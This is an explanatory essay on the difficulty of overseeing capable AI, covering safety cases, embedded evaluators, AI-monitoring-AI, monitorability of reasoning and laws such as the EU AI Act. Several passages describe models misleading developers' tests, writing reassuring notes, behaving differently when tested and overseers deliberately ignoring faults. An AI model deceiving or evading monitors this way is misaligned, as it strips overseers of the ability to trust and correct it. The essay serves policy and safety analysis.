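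An argument that a model is safe has to break down into parts that people can judge, which is difficult. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but there is no such proof that a model will not betray us. If a model is weak, its developer can argue that it is unable to do serious harm, and support this with tests. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to show that it wouldn't do it. That claim depends on the model's aims, which are much harder to check than its abilities.

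Good reviews also take time. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent roughly 78 working days in total reviewing only one type of risk from one model. If they had worked full-time, they would have needed about two and a half weeks, slightly longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait but well within a 60-day one.

Companies could also write safety cases that satisfy the rules without making anyone safer. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could define a risk report that is hard to game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and another that it takes seriously. In Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators can't yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. If so, approving models one at a time could let companies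 "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

To counter gaming, Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects them to check "nuts and bolts", such as whether the company follows the training practices it claims to. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators, but thezvi says the evaluators are getting less than employee-like access because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators could catch a company that misreports its tests, but they would find it much harder to catch a model that misled the company's own staff, because they would be relying on many of the same tests.

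### Using AI to oversee AI

AI systems are the only overseers that can read as fast as other AI systems write. Chan and colleagues think automated tools might eventually oversee AI research better than people can, or more cheaply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei likewise expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI.

Using one AI system to oversee another can become circular. If people can't tell whether a capable system is trustworthy, they may not be able to tell whether an equally capable overseer is either. Adding a third system to check the overseer leaves them with the same question about the third.

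People can gain confidence in an AI overseer in two ways. They can use a weaker one that they have studied thoroughly, although every extra step in a chain of such overseers is another chance to fail. They can also judge an overseer by its results. A company that hides 200 faults in a program can measure how many an AI overseer finds without understanding how it finds them. But people can plant only faults that they can think of or that another AI system proposes. An overseer with an excellent score might still miss a kind of fault that nobody had imagined, or deliberately ignore the faults that matter.

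AI oversight also leaves people with more work than they might expect. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An AI overseer catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 2,000 false alarms a day and 9 or 10 true ones, so somebody has to investigate roughly 210 alarms for each harmful action they find. Better overseers would reduce this work. A company could also give the alarms to another AI system, but it would then depend on one more system it can't fully check.

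AI companies hope to automate research on alignment and oversight too, which might let safety improve as fast as capability. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can check whether it has made a model better at mathematics by looking at the model's scores, but when it tries to make a model more honest, it may see the same improvement whether the model has become honest or has learned to hide its lies. AI could therefore speed up both kinds of research and still widen the oversight gap. To find out whether this is happening, Chan and colleagues suggest asking a company's safety researchers and its other researchers how much AI speeds up their work.

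### Examining reasoning and internals

An overseer who reads a model's written reasoning, or measures its internal activity, may find a problem that its answers don't show. If a model approves a faulty program, for example, its written reasoning might describe the fault and a decision not to mention it. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell from such evidence what a model is doing and why.

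This approach deals with hidden aims more directly than the others. It can also help overseers who are less capable than the model, because they might recognize a plan to deceive without being able to judge the chemistry or code involved. But the evidence has to reflect what drives the model's behavior. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and it therefore wants monitorability to be the main condition for passing the first capability threshold.

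Such a decline has several plausible causes. A stronger model can do more of a task without writing anything down. Training that rewards reassuring notes might teach a model to write them regardless of what it is doing. Chan and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a model might reason openly only when it believes nobody is checking.

Researchers can measure monitorability by giving a model a secret reason to act in some way and checking whether an overseer finds it in the model's notes. If overseers find the secret less and less often, the company has some warning that it should stop and investigate. Most other safeguards offer less warning. The warning is incomplete, because a test with an artificial secret may not show how well overseers would find an aim that developed during training.

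To keep reasoning readable, developers may have to give up training methods that would produce a more capable model. A company that does this alone could fall behind its competitors. Outside evaluators would also need access to details that companies regard as trade secrets.

### Which rules assume an overseer who understands

Laws and agreements vary in how much they expect overseers to understand.

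| Rule | Status | Who has to understand the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The people who oversee it |
| Annual audits in Illinois | From 2028 | The auditors, if they are to judge more than the company's procedures |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | The outside auditors, to a similar extent |
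| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build the next | Amodei's proposal | Nobody, to enforce it; the people who study the model, to benefit |
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Bill in the US Congress | Nobody, once a regulator knows which systems it covers |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies most explicitly on overseers understanding the system. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output and stop them. The European Union has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

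Gaube and colleagues explain that a stop button isn't enough, because an overseer must be able to recognise when to intervene as well as have the power to do so. A company that gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. The least demanding kind of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is taking over when a system fails, but even that may be impossible when the capability gap is large. If an AI system ran a chemical plant in a way that no engineer understood, switching it off could be as dangerous as leaving it on.

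Article 14 may also not apply to many AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the high-risk rules cover AI in certain regulated products and eight areas of use, including justice and education, so an agent outside these may not count as high-risk. They also argue that the Act is based on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and that its risks then stay fairly stable. An agent that adapts and picks up new tools may not fit either assumption.

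Audits require less of the overseer, because an accountant can confirm that a company carried out its promised tests without knowing whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model. Audits are useful against careless or dishonest companies but do little about a wide capability gap. An annual audit may also describe models the company has already replaced. The White House accord has the further weakness that companies can ignore it. The Associated Press reported in September that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

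US states have so far led on AI regulation. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, supports many of his proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He wrote on X that the company had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

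A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. A regulator could enforce the ban without being able to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning. But it would have to decide when a system had surpassed people, which is difficult because the strongest systems are already ahead on some tasks and behind on others. If the regulator waited until a system was ahead on nearly everything, the ban might come too late, but if it acted when a system was ahead on only a few tasks, it could outlaw systems that people can still oversee.
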